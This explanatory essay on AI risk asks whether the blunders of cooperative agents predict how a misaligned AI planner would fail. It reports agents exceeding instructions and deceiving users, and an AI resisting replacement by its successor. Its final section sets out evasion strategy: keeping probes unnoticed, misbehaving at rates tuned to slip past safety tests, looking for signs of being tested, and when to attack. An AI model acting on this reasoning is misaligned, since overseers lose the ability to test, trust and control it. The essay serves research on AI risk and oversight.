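# Do the blunders of cooperative AI assistants predict how a misaligned planner would fail?

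## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, step by step, with little human direction. Agents write code, answer customers and order supplies. They sometimes blunder, meaning they make mistakes that a competent person with ordinary knowledge of the situation would not make. Optimists about AI risk infer that an AI working against people would also blunder, early and visibly. Critics think the blunders of an agent that is trying to help are poor evidence about an AI with something to hide.

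A small case from 2025 illustrates the dispute between the two sides. The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers paid through the payment app Venmo, and for a time, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent told them to send their money to an account it had made up. The part of its instructions that Anthropic published includes a name, an email address, two locations and a starting balance, but no payment account, so the agent may have invented one because it hadn't been given one.

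An agent that wanted to steal the shop's takings would need a real account that it controlled. If it invented one, it would collect nothing, and customers would soon complain. The optimists' intuition is that blunders like this would make a misaligned agent fail. Critics reply that an agent trying to steal would check whether the money had arrived, and so could notice its mistake.

### What an agent can know

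Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition engineers have largely settled on. A language model is a program that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Some of the text it produces is a command, such as a web search or a price change. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

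At each step, the model can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in front of it, called the context window. The window is a limited working memory. The usual design relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, or ten billion pairs for a window of 100,000. As the window fills, models recall its contents less accurately, so on long jobs agents summarise what has happened so far, or write notes outside the window and read them back later. The shop agent kept its balances and cash-flow projections in such notes. This works, but a summary can leave out a detail that matters a week later, and when an error gets into the notes, the agent reads it back with the rest.

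Situational knowledge is knowledge of one's own circumstances: what one is, where one runs, who is watching, what is real, and what has already happened. Researchers mostly call it situational awareness. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe it as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge applies to oneself and one's present context, and using it. Their examples include knowing how human supervisors will respond to a given behaviour and which interface connects the system to the world. They treat the skill as a matter of degree that testers can measure from behaviour, and they distinguish it from awareness in the philosophical sense.

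*Taken out of context* (2023) counts a model as situationally aware only if its knowledge is "self-locating". In the paper's example, a man can know some facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know in detail how developers test systems of its type and not apply any of that to the test it is taking. Models acquired the factual knowledge early. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about such things as its architecture and training. But a plan depends on using these facts unprompted in the middle of a task, which is harder than answering questions about them.

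A model can answer chemistry questions well and still be unable to give today's date. Facts of chemistry stay the same and appear many times in the training text, whereas a statement of today's date is true only on the day someone writes it. Developers stop collecting text at a point called the training cutoff, and people go on using the model for months or years afterwards. Nothing in the training text can show how long ago the cutoff was.

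In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) measured which year language models implicitly treat as current. They gave a model the opening words "In [year] there" and looked at the verb it predicted next. "Was" or "were" implies that the year is past, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it is not. They took the model's implicit current year to be the first year y for which p_y(past) < p_y(future), where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to each group of verbs after year y. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained on raw text, this year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average.

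They also asked the models directly for the current year. In the two models whose training they followed, the answers varied from prompt to prompt until developers trained the models further on example responses. After that, both models always answered 2023, the year of their data cutoff. Stating a different year in the instructions changed the answer as intended in 94.6% of attempts, over 351 target years, but shifted the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%.

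The 13 models are small by current standards, and using the wrong tense is very different from missing a deadline. Still, the experiment isolates a knowledge gap, meaning a missing or false belief about the situation. This gap is unrelated to aims, and a correct instruction closes it only partly. A similar gap plausibly explains why an agent might claim to have a body, because people with bodies, jobs and bank accounts wrote nearly all the first-person text from which models learn.

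Some blunders have causes other than missing knowledge. The shop agent also let customers talk it into discounts, and Anthropic suspected that the agent's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. Even an agent with all the relevant information can give in this way. Some knowledge gaps also have causes other than training. The operators had Andon Labs act as the wholesalers without making this apparent to the agent.

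### The AI we can watch and the AI we worry about

The shop agent was a cooperative assistant, an agent trying to do what its users and operators want. A misaligned planner is an AI that takes many steps toward an aim its developers would reject, while considering how they are likely to react.

Ngo and colleagues explain why better knowledge would not turn the second into the first. They distinguish an AI that acts incompetently in an unfamiliar setting from one that competently pursues the wrong goal there. Their example of a wrong goal comes from a toy game that rewards opening boxes, each of which takes a key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters reversed this, the system kept skilfully collecting keys, most of which were now useless.

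A system can choose actions by planning with a learned model of consequences, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which gives the probability of arriving in state s_t after taking action a_{t−1} in state s_{t−1}, and a learned measure of how good each outcome is. Improving the model of consequences should reduce blunders, but if the measure of goodness is wrong, the same improvement makes the system better at getting the wrong thing. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve the model of consequences.

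Nobody has confirmed a case of a misaligned planner. The closest known cases are incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions or hid what they had done. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, but the count includes behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert, and they detected no catastrophic scheming. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains 25 cases with both overreach (the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope) and deception. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described unsanctioned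 actions by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Such incidents meet parts of the definition of a misaligned planner, but an aim that persists through a long plan is harder to establish, and a transcript of a single episode is rarely enough to do so.

Anyone who predicts how a misaligned planner would fail is therefore reasoning from AI systems we can observe to ones we cannot. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* flatly rejects this kind of reasoning. It argues that nobody would study the hand-written computer opponents in shooting games of the 2000s and apply the findings to language models, and that the limits of language models likewise need not be the limits of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). The warning is fair, but how far it applies depends on how much the later system has in common with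 the earlier one. If the first dangerous AI is a language model with tools, notes and a context window, at least some of the limits should carry over.

### The inference, step by step

The optimists' case has five steps:

1. Today's agents lack situational knowledge. They are often wrong about what they are, who is watching, what is real or what has already happened.
2. The lack comes from how developers build agents, not from what the agents want.
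3. Developers will build an early misaligned AI in the same way, so it will have the same gaps.
4. Plans against people need situational knowledge.
5. So the early plans of a misaligned AI will fail visibly.

Critics make two objections. The first, to step 5, is that a deliberate planner would probe, verify and wait. Critics who make it accept that the planner has gaps in its knowledge, and even that a plan against people would need the missing knowledge, but they deny that the planner would act before filling those gaps. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough.

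The other objection is that the agents observed so far were neither trying hard nor hiding anything. This challenges step 2. If a shop agent invents an account number because nothing in its training or task made the number worth checking, then the blunder does depend on what the agent wants, and an agent that wanted the money might look the number up. The lack of hiding also weakens the word "visibly" in step 5, since past failures were easy to see partly because no one was concealing them.

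Step 3 is open to doubt for another reason. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a prominent optimist on this point, argues in *The bullseye framework* that developers will remove the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its intended job and leave the rest, so an AGI will be especially flawed at things like conquering the planet. A reader replied that developers may well train an AI in many of the abilities that conquest would take, such as strategic planning, getting people to do what it wants and controlling physical systems. In the discussion of an earlier post, *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal conceded part of this, saying that an AI trained across a huge range of domains is far more likely to succeed at a takeover than one built for, say, mathematics. Agents that run shops, write software and negotiate by email look more like the broadly trained kind.

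Step 4 is the least controversial, although plans vary greatly in how much knowledge they need. Running a secret organisation takes detailed, current knowledge of who knows what, while behaving well for the time being takes very little.

### Failing, getting noticed and looking hostile

Step 5 draws three conclusions at once: the plan fails, people notice that something has failed, and they understand it as the AI acting against them. A visible failure is one where all three are true, and each can be true without the next.

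The word "fails" also needs defining. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. Whether such an attempt would count as a failed plan or a modest success depends on what the agents were trying to achieve.

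A plan can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server, hits a permission error and goes back to work, leaving only a line in a log. In METR's catalogue of incidents, five involve steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. Routine monitoring could have caught every one of them if it had been applied.

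Recognition is the hardest of the three to secure. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on which disasters might prompt governments to act, separates whether an event makes an impression from whether people attribute it to AI. COVID-19 shows the difference, since everybody noticed it but its origin is still in dispute. Recognising hostility takes one more step, because people can know that an AI caused some harm and still think it was an error. If the shop agent had sent customers to a real account of its own and, when asked, had said that it must have made the number up, staff who had watched it sell metal cubes below cost would probably have believed it. A long record of innocent blunders supports the first conclusion, that early plans would fail, but it may count against the third, because people could explain the next harm as another blunder.

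### What each kind of evidence can establish

Trials in which AI agents run real shops for weeks under ordinary conditions test step 1 directly. Repeating these trials with newer models and better tools shows how fast the gaps close. The trials cannot settle how a misaligned planner would behave, because the agents in them are trying to help.

Simulations that give the agent something to win bear on the objection that nobody was trying hard, but they have weaknesses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that models may behave differently if they infer they are being tested, and that prompting a model towards bad behaviour shows what it can do rather than what it tends to do.

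Waiting is a good strategy only for a planner that can tell which plans will work, so experiments on whether models can predict their own failures are relevant to step 5. Statistical studies of error test whether mistakes are random or consistently biased in one direction. Random error would spoil a long plan whatever its aim, whereas a consistent bias is closer to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

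Incidents are the only evidence about agents that went against instructions in situations no laboratory designed, so they are the best evidence on noticing and recognition. But the record is biased because it includes only incidents that somebody caught and wrote down and, for the X transcripts, also chose to post. It would miss attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed without anyone noticing.

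## The argument that early plans would fail in plain sight

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, expects early plans to fail because all complex software has bugs and all human beings have mental flaws. He argues that people should therefore expect an AGI to be flawed too until somebody shows otherwise. He also expects developers to fix only the flaws that matter for an AI's intended job, so an AI built to make paperclips could keep any errors it has about geopolitics.

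An AI might find and fix its own errors, but titotal replies that the process of correction is flawed as well. His example is an AI that reasons by Bayes' rule and starts out almost 100% certain that the earth is flat. Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds on a belief according to how much likelier that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. If the AI starts at a million to one in favour of a flat earth, and each new piece of evidence is a thousand times likelier on a round one, two pieces bring it to even odds and a third makes the odds a thousand to one in favour of a round earth. Only an AI with complete or near-complete certainty is stuck and has to explain the evidence away with a conspiracy theory. Most knowledge gaps don't involve such certainty. The shop agent could have corrected its invented payment account as soon as it looked for the real one. So the argument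 that flaws would last depends mostly on AIs lacking easy access to the evidence that would correct them.

### Two thresholds

In the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal distinguishes an AI that is intelligent and bug-free enough to escape and attempt an attack on humanity from one that could succeed in subjugating everybody. He believes the second requires much more ability, so he expects a huge number of AI versions that could attempt an attack but would fail. If an unreleased test version can already escape, it will be among the first to attack.

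His reason is that nobody can practise most of what a takeover involves. An AI could read every manual on backflips and still fall on its first attempt in a robot body. Similarly, there is no training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so an AI that tried would have to guess at some steps and would get some of them wrong. If people discovered the conspiracy before the AI was ready to defeat them, the AI would lose. *Contra EY* raises the same doubt about a scenario from the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI sends blueprints to unsuspecting protein-printing companies and takes over the world soon afterwards. The scenario assumes that the AI can both design and carry out the plan without the trial and error that human inventors need.

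One reader of titotal's post thought the two thresholds might be close together, because AI systems passed through the near-human range quickly in many fields where machine learning has succeeded. In Go, by this reader's account, it took a few months to get from beating some good players to being clearly better than the best one alive. titotal answered that this happens where an AI can learn at machine speed, by playing against itself or from huge amounts of data in a convenient format. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected, partly because they have to cope with freak events that only occur at real-world speed. He thinks most of the work in a takeover is more like driving than Go.

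Both could be right about different plans. An AI that breaks into a computer learns within seconds whether the break-in worked, and its developers can build thousands of practice targets. An AI that deceives a dozen people for two years gets slow and ambiguous feedback, and one mistake may end the attempt. The thresholds could therefore be close together for a plan that relies mostly on break-ins and far apart for one that depends on keeping people fooled.

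The distance between the lower and higher thresholds determines how many AIs fall between them. Suppose developers release ten capable models a year. If crossing the gap takes three years, thirty models arrive in that time, and even if few of them are hostile, there is a reasonable chance of seeing a failed attack. If it takes two months, only one or two models arrive. METR judged that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one, which suggests that the gap exists but doesn't show how wide it is.

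The same reader objected that developers will keep fixing an AGI after its first version, and that things may only start to go wrong once they have removed enough bugs for it to be dangerous. titotal accepts that better versions will follow, but argues that they will arrive in a world that already contains many weaker AGIs, which people can study or use against a rogue one.

### Simulating the first attack

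In a later essay, titotal asks when the first attack would come. A hostile AI could hide its aims for a while, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, but titotal argues that it could not hide forever. A more powerful AI with different goals might appear and destroy it, or people might discover its plans, shut it down or ban AI altogether. Each hostile AI therefore has to choose when to attack, based on how strong it thinks it is.

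His simplest model has a thousand hostile AIs plotting at once. Each one estimates T, the number of years it must prepare to have, say, an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The true value of T is ten years. The AIs' estimates are right on average and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds lie between eight and twelve. The simulation draws a thousand estimates and records the lowest, because the most optimistic AI attacks first.

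Over many runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and it never came close to ten. This is because the lowest of a thousand draws typically lies slightly more than three standard deviations below the average, and 10 − 3.1 × 2 = 3.8. With only ten plotters, the most likely time rose to 7.5 years, which is still too early. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the chance that all n AIs wait long enough is (1/2)ⁿ, or about 0.1% for ten AIs and 12.5% for three. The spread of the estimates affects how early the first attack comes, but not this chance.

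In a second version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. The preparation an AI actually needs falls from ten years for the earliest to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

titotal also found a case in which the AIs win. He spread the releases over 50 years and had the true preparation time fall from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation from ten years to 0.1. The first attack then came from a late and well-prepared AI. An early AI that is three standard deviations too optimistic still plans to wait 70 years in this version, and by then much better AIs have overtaken it. When he lowered the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again, since the same optimist would now wait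 only 40 years. Delay thus helps the AIs if capabilities improve quickly and the early errors are not too large. He considers this unlikely, and adds that it would at least give people longer to catch the plotters.

He calls all of these simulations illustrative and warns against treating them as serious predictions. He picked the inputs himself, and nobody has measured how widely AIs' estimates of their own chances of conquest would vary. He also concedes that the argument fails if AI improves so fast that it goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once.

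The model also leaves out what happens after the first AI attacks. An AI that attacks after 7.5 years instead of ten may still have a decent chance of winning, depending on how quickly its chances grow with preparation. The AIs in the model also never revise their estimates. An AI that understood the statistics might reason that the first plotter to feel ready has probably overrated itself, much as experienced bidders at an auction lower their bids because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value. titotal considers AIs that wait until they are 99.999% sure, but doubts that every AI would be so careful. An extreme maximiser might attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success if it valued the prize highly enough.

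### Fifty AIs and one mistake

Peter McCluskey reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation in *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023), a post on his blog Bayesian Investor. He assumes that AI progress is no more than five times as fast as in the previous decade, that the leading AIs are at least as varied as they were when he wrote, and that they are not much more risk-averse than people. He therefore expects the leading AIs to differ widely in how well they judge their own abilities. He concludes that some AI will mistakenly believe it can take over the world before any AI can, and that, on mildly pessimistic assumptions about its goals, it will try.

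McCluskey expects these AIs to be well calibrated about things they can easily test. Manipulating public opinion gives decent feedback, so he thinks an early AGI would do it better than the US government or Google. Fighting a war, however, requires causal models that are hard to test. Where an AI has no direct evidence, it might rely on what it has read, and McCluskey imagines one or two AGIs being swayed by Yudkowsky's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build advanced nanotechnology. General intelligence wouldn't automatically fill this gap in knowledge, and an AI might not have time to fill it, since rivals with different values might be preparing their own attempts. His gut feeling is that something like this has over a 10% chance of happening.

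When there are many hostile AIs, it can be likely that at least one acts on a misjudgment, even if each rarely makes one. Suppose there are 50, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it would win. The chance that at least one acts is then about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If each attempt's true chance of success is 5%, there is about a 59% chance that at least one AI tries and every attempt fails, and about a 5% chance that at least one succeeds.

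The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs decide independently. Fifty copies of one model with the same information would probably make the same judgement, so the chance that any of them acts falls to about 2%. If the 50 AIs come from five unrelated models, there are five separate judgements and the chance is 9.6%. AIs from rival companies have also learned from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If all 50 copies make the same mistake, they might attack together, with a better chance of success than the 5% that one would have alone.

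Copies of a model do not always share the same drives. The pseudonymous writer yrimon, in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, distinguishes purposefulness within a single session from "global purposefulness", the degree to which different instances of an AI share drives. Shared drives have to come from what the instances have in common, which is mainly the trained network. If an AI responds mostly to its context, its instances will pursue different aims, and people could use some of them to guard against others. yrimon expects shared memory, learning during deployment and training on longer tasks to increase global purposefulness.

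This is a problem for the selection argument, which needs many AIs that all have hostile aims but misjudge their strength independently. If the aims come from the trained network, the mistakes may well come from there too, and the 50 copies may amount to only a few independent judgements. If context dominates, the mistakes will vary more, but so will the aims, and most instances may have no reason to attack. If only one AI in ten is hostile, the 2% chance per AI becomes 0.2%, and the chance of at least one attempt among 50 independent AIs falls from 64% to 9.5%. titotal also says that the number of warning shots depends directly on how often AIs turn malevolent. He finds this reassuring either way, because a world with few hostile AIs would have many friendly ones to help.

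AIs' errors may also lean in the same direction. In titotal's argument, the AIs are right on average, but if AIs generally overrate themselves, which experimenters have begun to test on ordinary tasks, more of them would attack too early. This shared bias would partly make up for the lack of independence among their errors, because the first attempt would no longer have to come from an unusually overconfident AI.

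### The sordid stumble

The AIs in these arguments hide their intentions successfully and misjudge only their strength. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, doubts that hiding would work. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he proposed the "Value Learning Thesis", which holds that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it those values interactively as its intelligence grows toward the human level.

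Goertzel sets out the conditions in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. People have to teach the values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, in real interactions as well as in the abstract. The AI must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Under these conditions, he says, actually having human values is "much easier than learning to fake them", because human values are a complicated web of judgements and a web of lies soon gets very complicated to keep up. He adds that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also points to mirror neurons, which he says let the human brain save effort by simulating other people with some of the machinery it uses to run itself. This is easier when the two people share values. He allows that the thesis may be truer of some AI designs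 than others.

Stuart Armstrong and a co-author later turned this criticism into a prediction, the "sordid stumble", that an AI lacking desirable values will reveal this to people through its behavior before it can deceive them about it. The LessWrong wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* links the name to Goertzel's scenario, but the two claims differ. Goertzel's thesis, if true, implies that a well-taught AI will rarely be misaligned, whereas the sordid stumble is about AIs that are misaligned anyway.

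Today's language models cast doubt on both claims. A model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including moral argument, lies and the ways people catch liars, and it does most of this before its developers train it to behave in any particular way. It therefore has to understand human values fairly well, whatever goals it ends up with. To fake good values, it may need little more than the recognition that behaving well serves its goals for now. If so, the extra difficulty of faking them, which Goertzel's argument relies on, is small.

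An AI's bad values may stay hidden even if it never lies. One commenter on the debate described an AI that wants only to maximise smiles. While it has no practical way to replace people, it honestly tries to make them happy, and it may seem more benevolent than most humans. LessWrong's entry also suggests that a stumble is less likely to the extent that many tasks reward general intelligence while few reward having exactly human goals.

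Goertzel's point about lies is stronger for long plans. An AI that says the same harmless thing to everyone has nothing to keep track of, but an AI running a conspiracy has to remember what it told each person. An agent with a limited context window would probably have to keep notes, which its operators could read. It could make the notes vague or write them in code, but that would make them less useful and more suspicious. The deceptions in METR's catalogue look more like stumbles than turns, but the catalogue includes only deceptions that people discovered, so it cannot show that most deceptions are stumbles.

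### Failed attempts can still do harm

titotal and McCluskey agree that overconfident AIs would go first, but they draw very different lessons from it. titotal sees failed attacks mainly as warnings. McCluskey lists outcomes that all end with people shutting the AI down or with the AI dying because it cannot maintain its own technology. The mildest is a "fire alarm". In the others, progress goes back a century, or so many people die that another primate species builds the next AGI, or the earth becomes lifeless.

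He started from the claim that an AI couldn't conquer the world because it would depend on people for electricity and semiconductors. That may well be true, but it only protects people if the AI knows it. An AI that overlooks its dependence could destroy the power grid it runs on, and its plan would fail in the sense that it would get nothing it wanted. An AI would need to get a great many things right to control the world, but perhaps only a few to wreck it. The ability to do enormous damage is therefore in effect a separate threshold, and nothing in titotal's argument implies that reaching it takes very high capability.

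yrimon makes this the main worry, and gives the example of an AI that bribes people into starting a nuclear war. Weak AIs might also act out of desperation. An AI that cannot yet make a more powerful successor share its goals has reason to fear being replaced, so it might attempt to stop the successor's release even if the attempt is unlikely to work. In yrimon's example, a GPT model tries to persuade every one of its users to contact their politicians and block the next version. That would be a visible failure of an almost harmless kind. One reader doubted that an AI would behave this way, since an assistant that developers train on separate tasks might go on improving itself without worrying about whether its goals survive.

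titotal does not claim that failed attacks would be harmless. He notes that history is full of would-be conquerors who failed and left a trail of blood. What he expects is that each failure makes the next attempt harder, because people learn the tactics used, increase monitoring and put more money into safety research. How much this matters is clear from the 50 AIs above. A 5% chance of a successful takeover may sound tolerable once, but if people change nothing and the same situation arises ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 39%, and that is without the AIs getting any better.

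In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that a misaligned AI could win. He disagreed that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He thought alignment was much like other scientific problems in which researchers improve by trial and error. He saw the main difficulty as institutional, because nothing forces anyone to solve the problem before building a more powerful AI. By this reasoning, a failed attack may give people all the information they need and still change very little.

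titotal's own fictional history shows how this could happen. At first, AIs escape onto the internet and people dismiss them as badly written malware. Chatbots then try to hack into bank accounts and are laughably bad at it, so people dismiss them too. The world only takes serious notice when an AI that was supposed to build a car factory tries to build a secret biological laboratory in the basement, and kills several people to cover it up. Several thousand more people die in a later outbreak before the major powers agree to ban AI development apart from a few closely monitored systems.

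He thinks it may not matter much whether people recognise an attack as hostile. Deaths caused by malicious and incompetent AIs can look very similar, and he doubts that the media or the public would care about the difference before demanding restrictions. This is plausible if the response is a ban or a pause, but less reassuring if developers try to repair the product. If they mistake a takeover attempt for a malfunction, they will try to make the AI more reliable, and a more reliable version will be better at trying again.

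## The argument that a planner would probe, verify and wait

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a scenario in which early AI systems cause accidents. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. It behaves well, and better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out.

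The next step in the argument is the treacherous turn. Even an AI with bad aims does best by cooperating while people can still shut it down or change its goals, but it has no reason to keep cooperating once nobody can stop it. Its values need not change, and, like the AI that wants only smiles, it may not be lying at the start. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants to make its project's sponsor happy gives helpful answers until it realises that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It may then hide the idea until it is strong enough to carry it out.

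If this is right, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to Shakespeare's King Lear, who asks his three daughters to declare how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. Lear learns little from the two eldest daughters' elaborate speeches, because anyone who wanted the land had reason to make one. People likewise learn little when an AI passes a safety test that it recognises. Suppose a new AI has a 10% chance of being a misaligned planner. If well-meaning AIs pass the test 99% of the time and planners pass it 95% of the time, a pass only lowers that chance to 9.6%. A failure would raise it to 36%, but failures are rare.

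Clumsiness in an agent with nothing to hide is also weak evidence of how a misaligned planner would fail. The shop agent, for example, had much less reason to check its account number than a thief would have. This objection applies to mistakes that more effort would have prevented. It is weaker when the agent had no way to get the missing fact, since an agent without a calendar cannot learn the date by being more motivated.

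A capable AI could also fake clumsiness. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that if people would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by appearing less capable. Bostrom imagines an AI that malfunctions in a "reassuring way", so that the engineers who examine the failure trust the next system more. The AI would have to predict how engineers will interpret a failure, which takes a great deal of situational knowledge. Faked clumsiness is therefore a poor explanation of the blunders of 2025, but a more serious possibility for later systems.

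One reader of Bostrom's passage objected that today's language models are already fairly general and are clearly not biding their time. They do what people ask because developers trained them to. If so, that is good news about their aims, but we can learn little from their blunders about an AI that is biding its time.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme on hidden behaviours in AI systems, describes attempts to produce a treacherous turn in agents that learned by trial and error. The agents were trained in simple environments that included an observer and rewarded a turn. None learned one on its own, although the evaluators could easily instil similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or having the agents imitate examples. A trial-and-error learner probably has to misbehave at exactly the right moment to discover that a turn is rewarded,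 whereas a language model might work this out by reasoning or take the idea from a story. The result is therefore only mildly reassuring about planners.

### Plans without backflips

titotal compared a takeover to a backflip that an AI has read about but never tried. In the discussion under *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a critic accepted the comparison and replied that an AI with good situational awareness wouldn't try the backflip. Training in many domains rewards an accurate view of the world, so the AI would probably know that it has bugs. It would choose a plan that doesn't need backflips, or manipulate a person into training it to do them. The critic had in mind a patient AI that slowly gains wealth and power by exploiting human conflicts and getting involved in crucial economic processes, all through an ordinary computer.

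titotal agreed that something like this was the most plausible route, perhaps through a company or small country that believes it controls the AI. He thought it orders of magnitude more likely to work than inventing nanotechnology from first principles, but he still expected an early AGI to fail at it, because a plan that depends on so many unpredictable people would include steps that the AI could not rehearse. Another commenter thought that the AI could simply put off those steps until it had improved itself enough to take them. On this view, the main questions are how fast it can improve and how long it has before a stronger rival appears.

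If a plan has 20 steps, the AI has an 80% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake is fatal, the plan works about 1% of the time. If the AI can practise 15 of the steps until it never gets them wrong, the chance rises to 33%, and the remaining risk comes from the five steps it cannot rehearse. The critic is right that an AI that knows its gaps can do much better than one that doesn't, and titotal is right that a few gaps may still make the plan fail. Much depends on whether the AI can recover from a mistake, which is easier when it is dealing with a computer than with a suspicious accomplice.

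### Probing

Probing means trying small things to learn how the world responds, such as opening a file to see whether access works or breaking a minor rule to see whether anybody objects. But people may notice these probes. If each probe independently has a 3% chance of being noticed, ten probes all go unnoticed 74% of the time, thirty 40% of the time (0.97³⁰), and a hundred 5% of the time.

Whether probing is worthwhile depends on how much the AI learns from it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success without probing and a 40% chance of making thirty probes without being caught, and people shut down any AI they catch. The probes are worthwhile only if they raise its chance of success above 12.5%, because 40% of 12.5% is 5%.

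The 3% risk will vary with the kind of probe. Asking which logs people review is more likely to raise suspicion than reading a manual, which looks like diligence. Staff who are used to an agent's innocent blunders may also explain a probe away. If they dismiss half of the probes they notice, the risk falls to 1.5% per probe, and the AI has a 64% chance of completing 30 probes without being caught. But once people take one probe seriously, they will watch more closely and search the old logs, so a probe that nobody noticed at the time can still expose the AI months later.

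*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works out how often a misaligned AI should misbehave if it cannot tell tests from real use. In the paper's example, the AI faces 1,000 tests, and misbehaving in any of them prevents its release. Each real task is worth 1 to the AI if it misbehaves and u if it complies, and never being released is worth 0. The AI therefore picks the probability d of misbehaving that maximises (1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [d + (1 − d)u]. If u is zero, the best d is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Testers catch this AI 63% of the time. If they miss it, it complies on 99.9% of real tasks.

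In the same formula, the best d is zero if u is more than about 0.001, so an AI that gets even a little out of ordinary work should pass every test and never misbehave. This is good for the developers as long as the AI cannot tell tests from real use. If it finds a reliable sign of being in a test, it can pass every test and misbehave afterwards, so that sign is probably the most valuable thing it could probe for.

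### Verifying

Verifying means checking that one step has worked before relying on it. The shop agent could have asked a customer for a one-dollar test payment and found out that the account didn't exist. Such checks take little effort and no unusual ability, so critics give the invented account little weight as evidence of how a misaligned planner would fail.

Checking on people is harder. An AI that bribes an official can see that he hasn't talked yet, but not whether he will. Every month of silence is somewhat encouraging, although he may only be waiting for investigators to finish gathering evidence. Testing his loyalty gives him another reason to worry.

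Verification also requires a source that the AI's overseers do not control. In the shop trial, Andon Labs played the wholesalers, so the agent could have emailed them repeatedly and received consistent answers from the people running the trial. A planner in a simulated company would have this problem with everything it checked. It could look for inconsistencies, but if it found none, it could still be in either the real world or a good simulation.

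In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein lists the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as one factor that could make war between humans and AIs more likely. An AI may know better than people do what it can do on a computer and still not know how a conflict would end.

### Waiting

An AI that cannot close a gap by probing or verifying can wait until it is stronger. Let p(now) be the chance that an attempt succeeds today, p(later) the chance that it succeeds after more preparation, and s the chance that the AI and its aim survive unchanged until then. If a failed attempt gains the AI nothing, and neither does losing its aim while it waits, acting now is worth p(now) and waiting is worth s × p(later). The AI should therefore act now if

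p(now) > s × p(later).

Suppose an AI's attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding now and a 50% chance later, and s is the chance that it still gets to make the later attempt. If s is 20%, waiting gives it a 10% chance overall, so it waits. If s is 5%, waiting gives it only 2.5%, so it acts now. The two options are equal when s is 10%.

A well-calibrated planner will attack even when it knows it has a 95% chance of failing, if its prospects from waiting are worse. It has made no mistake about its own strength, and it may have probed and verified everything it could. Overconfidence, which the optimists point to, is therefore not the only reason to expect premature attacks.

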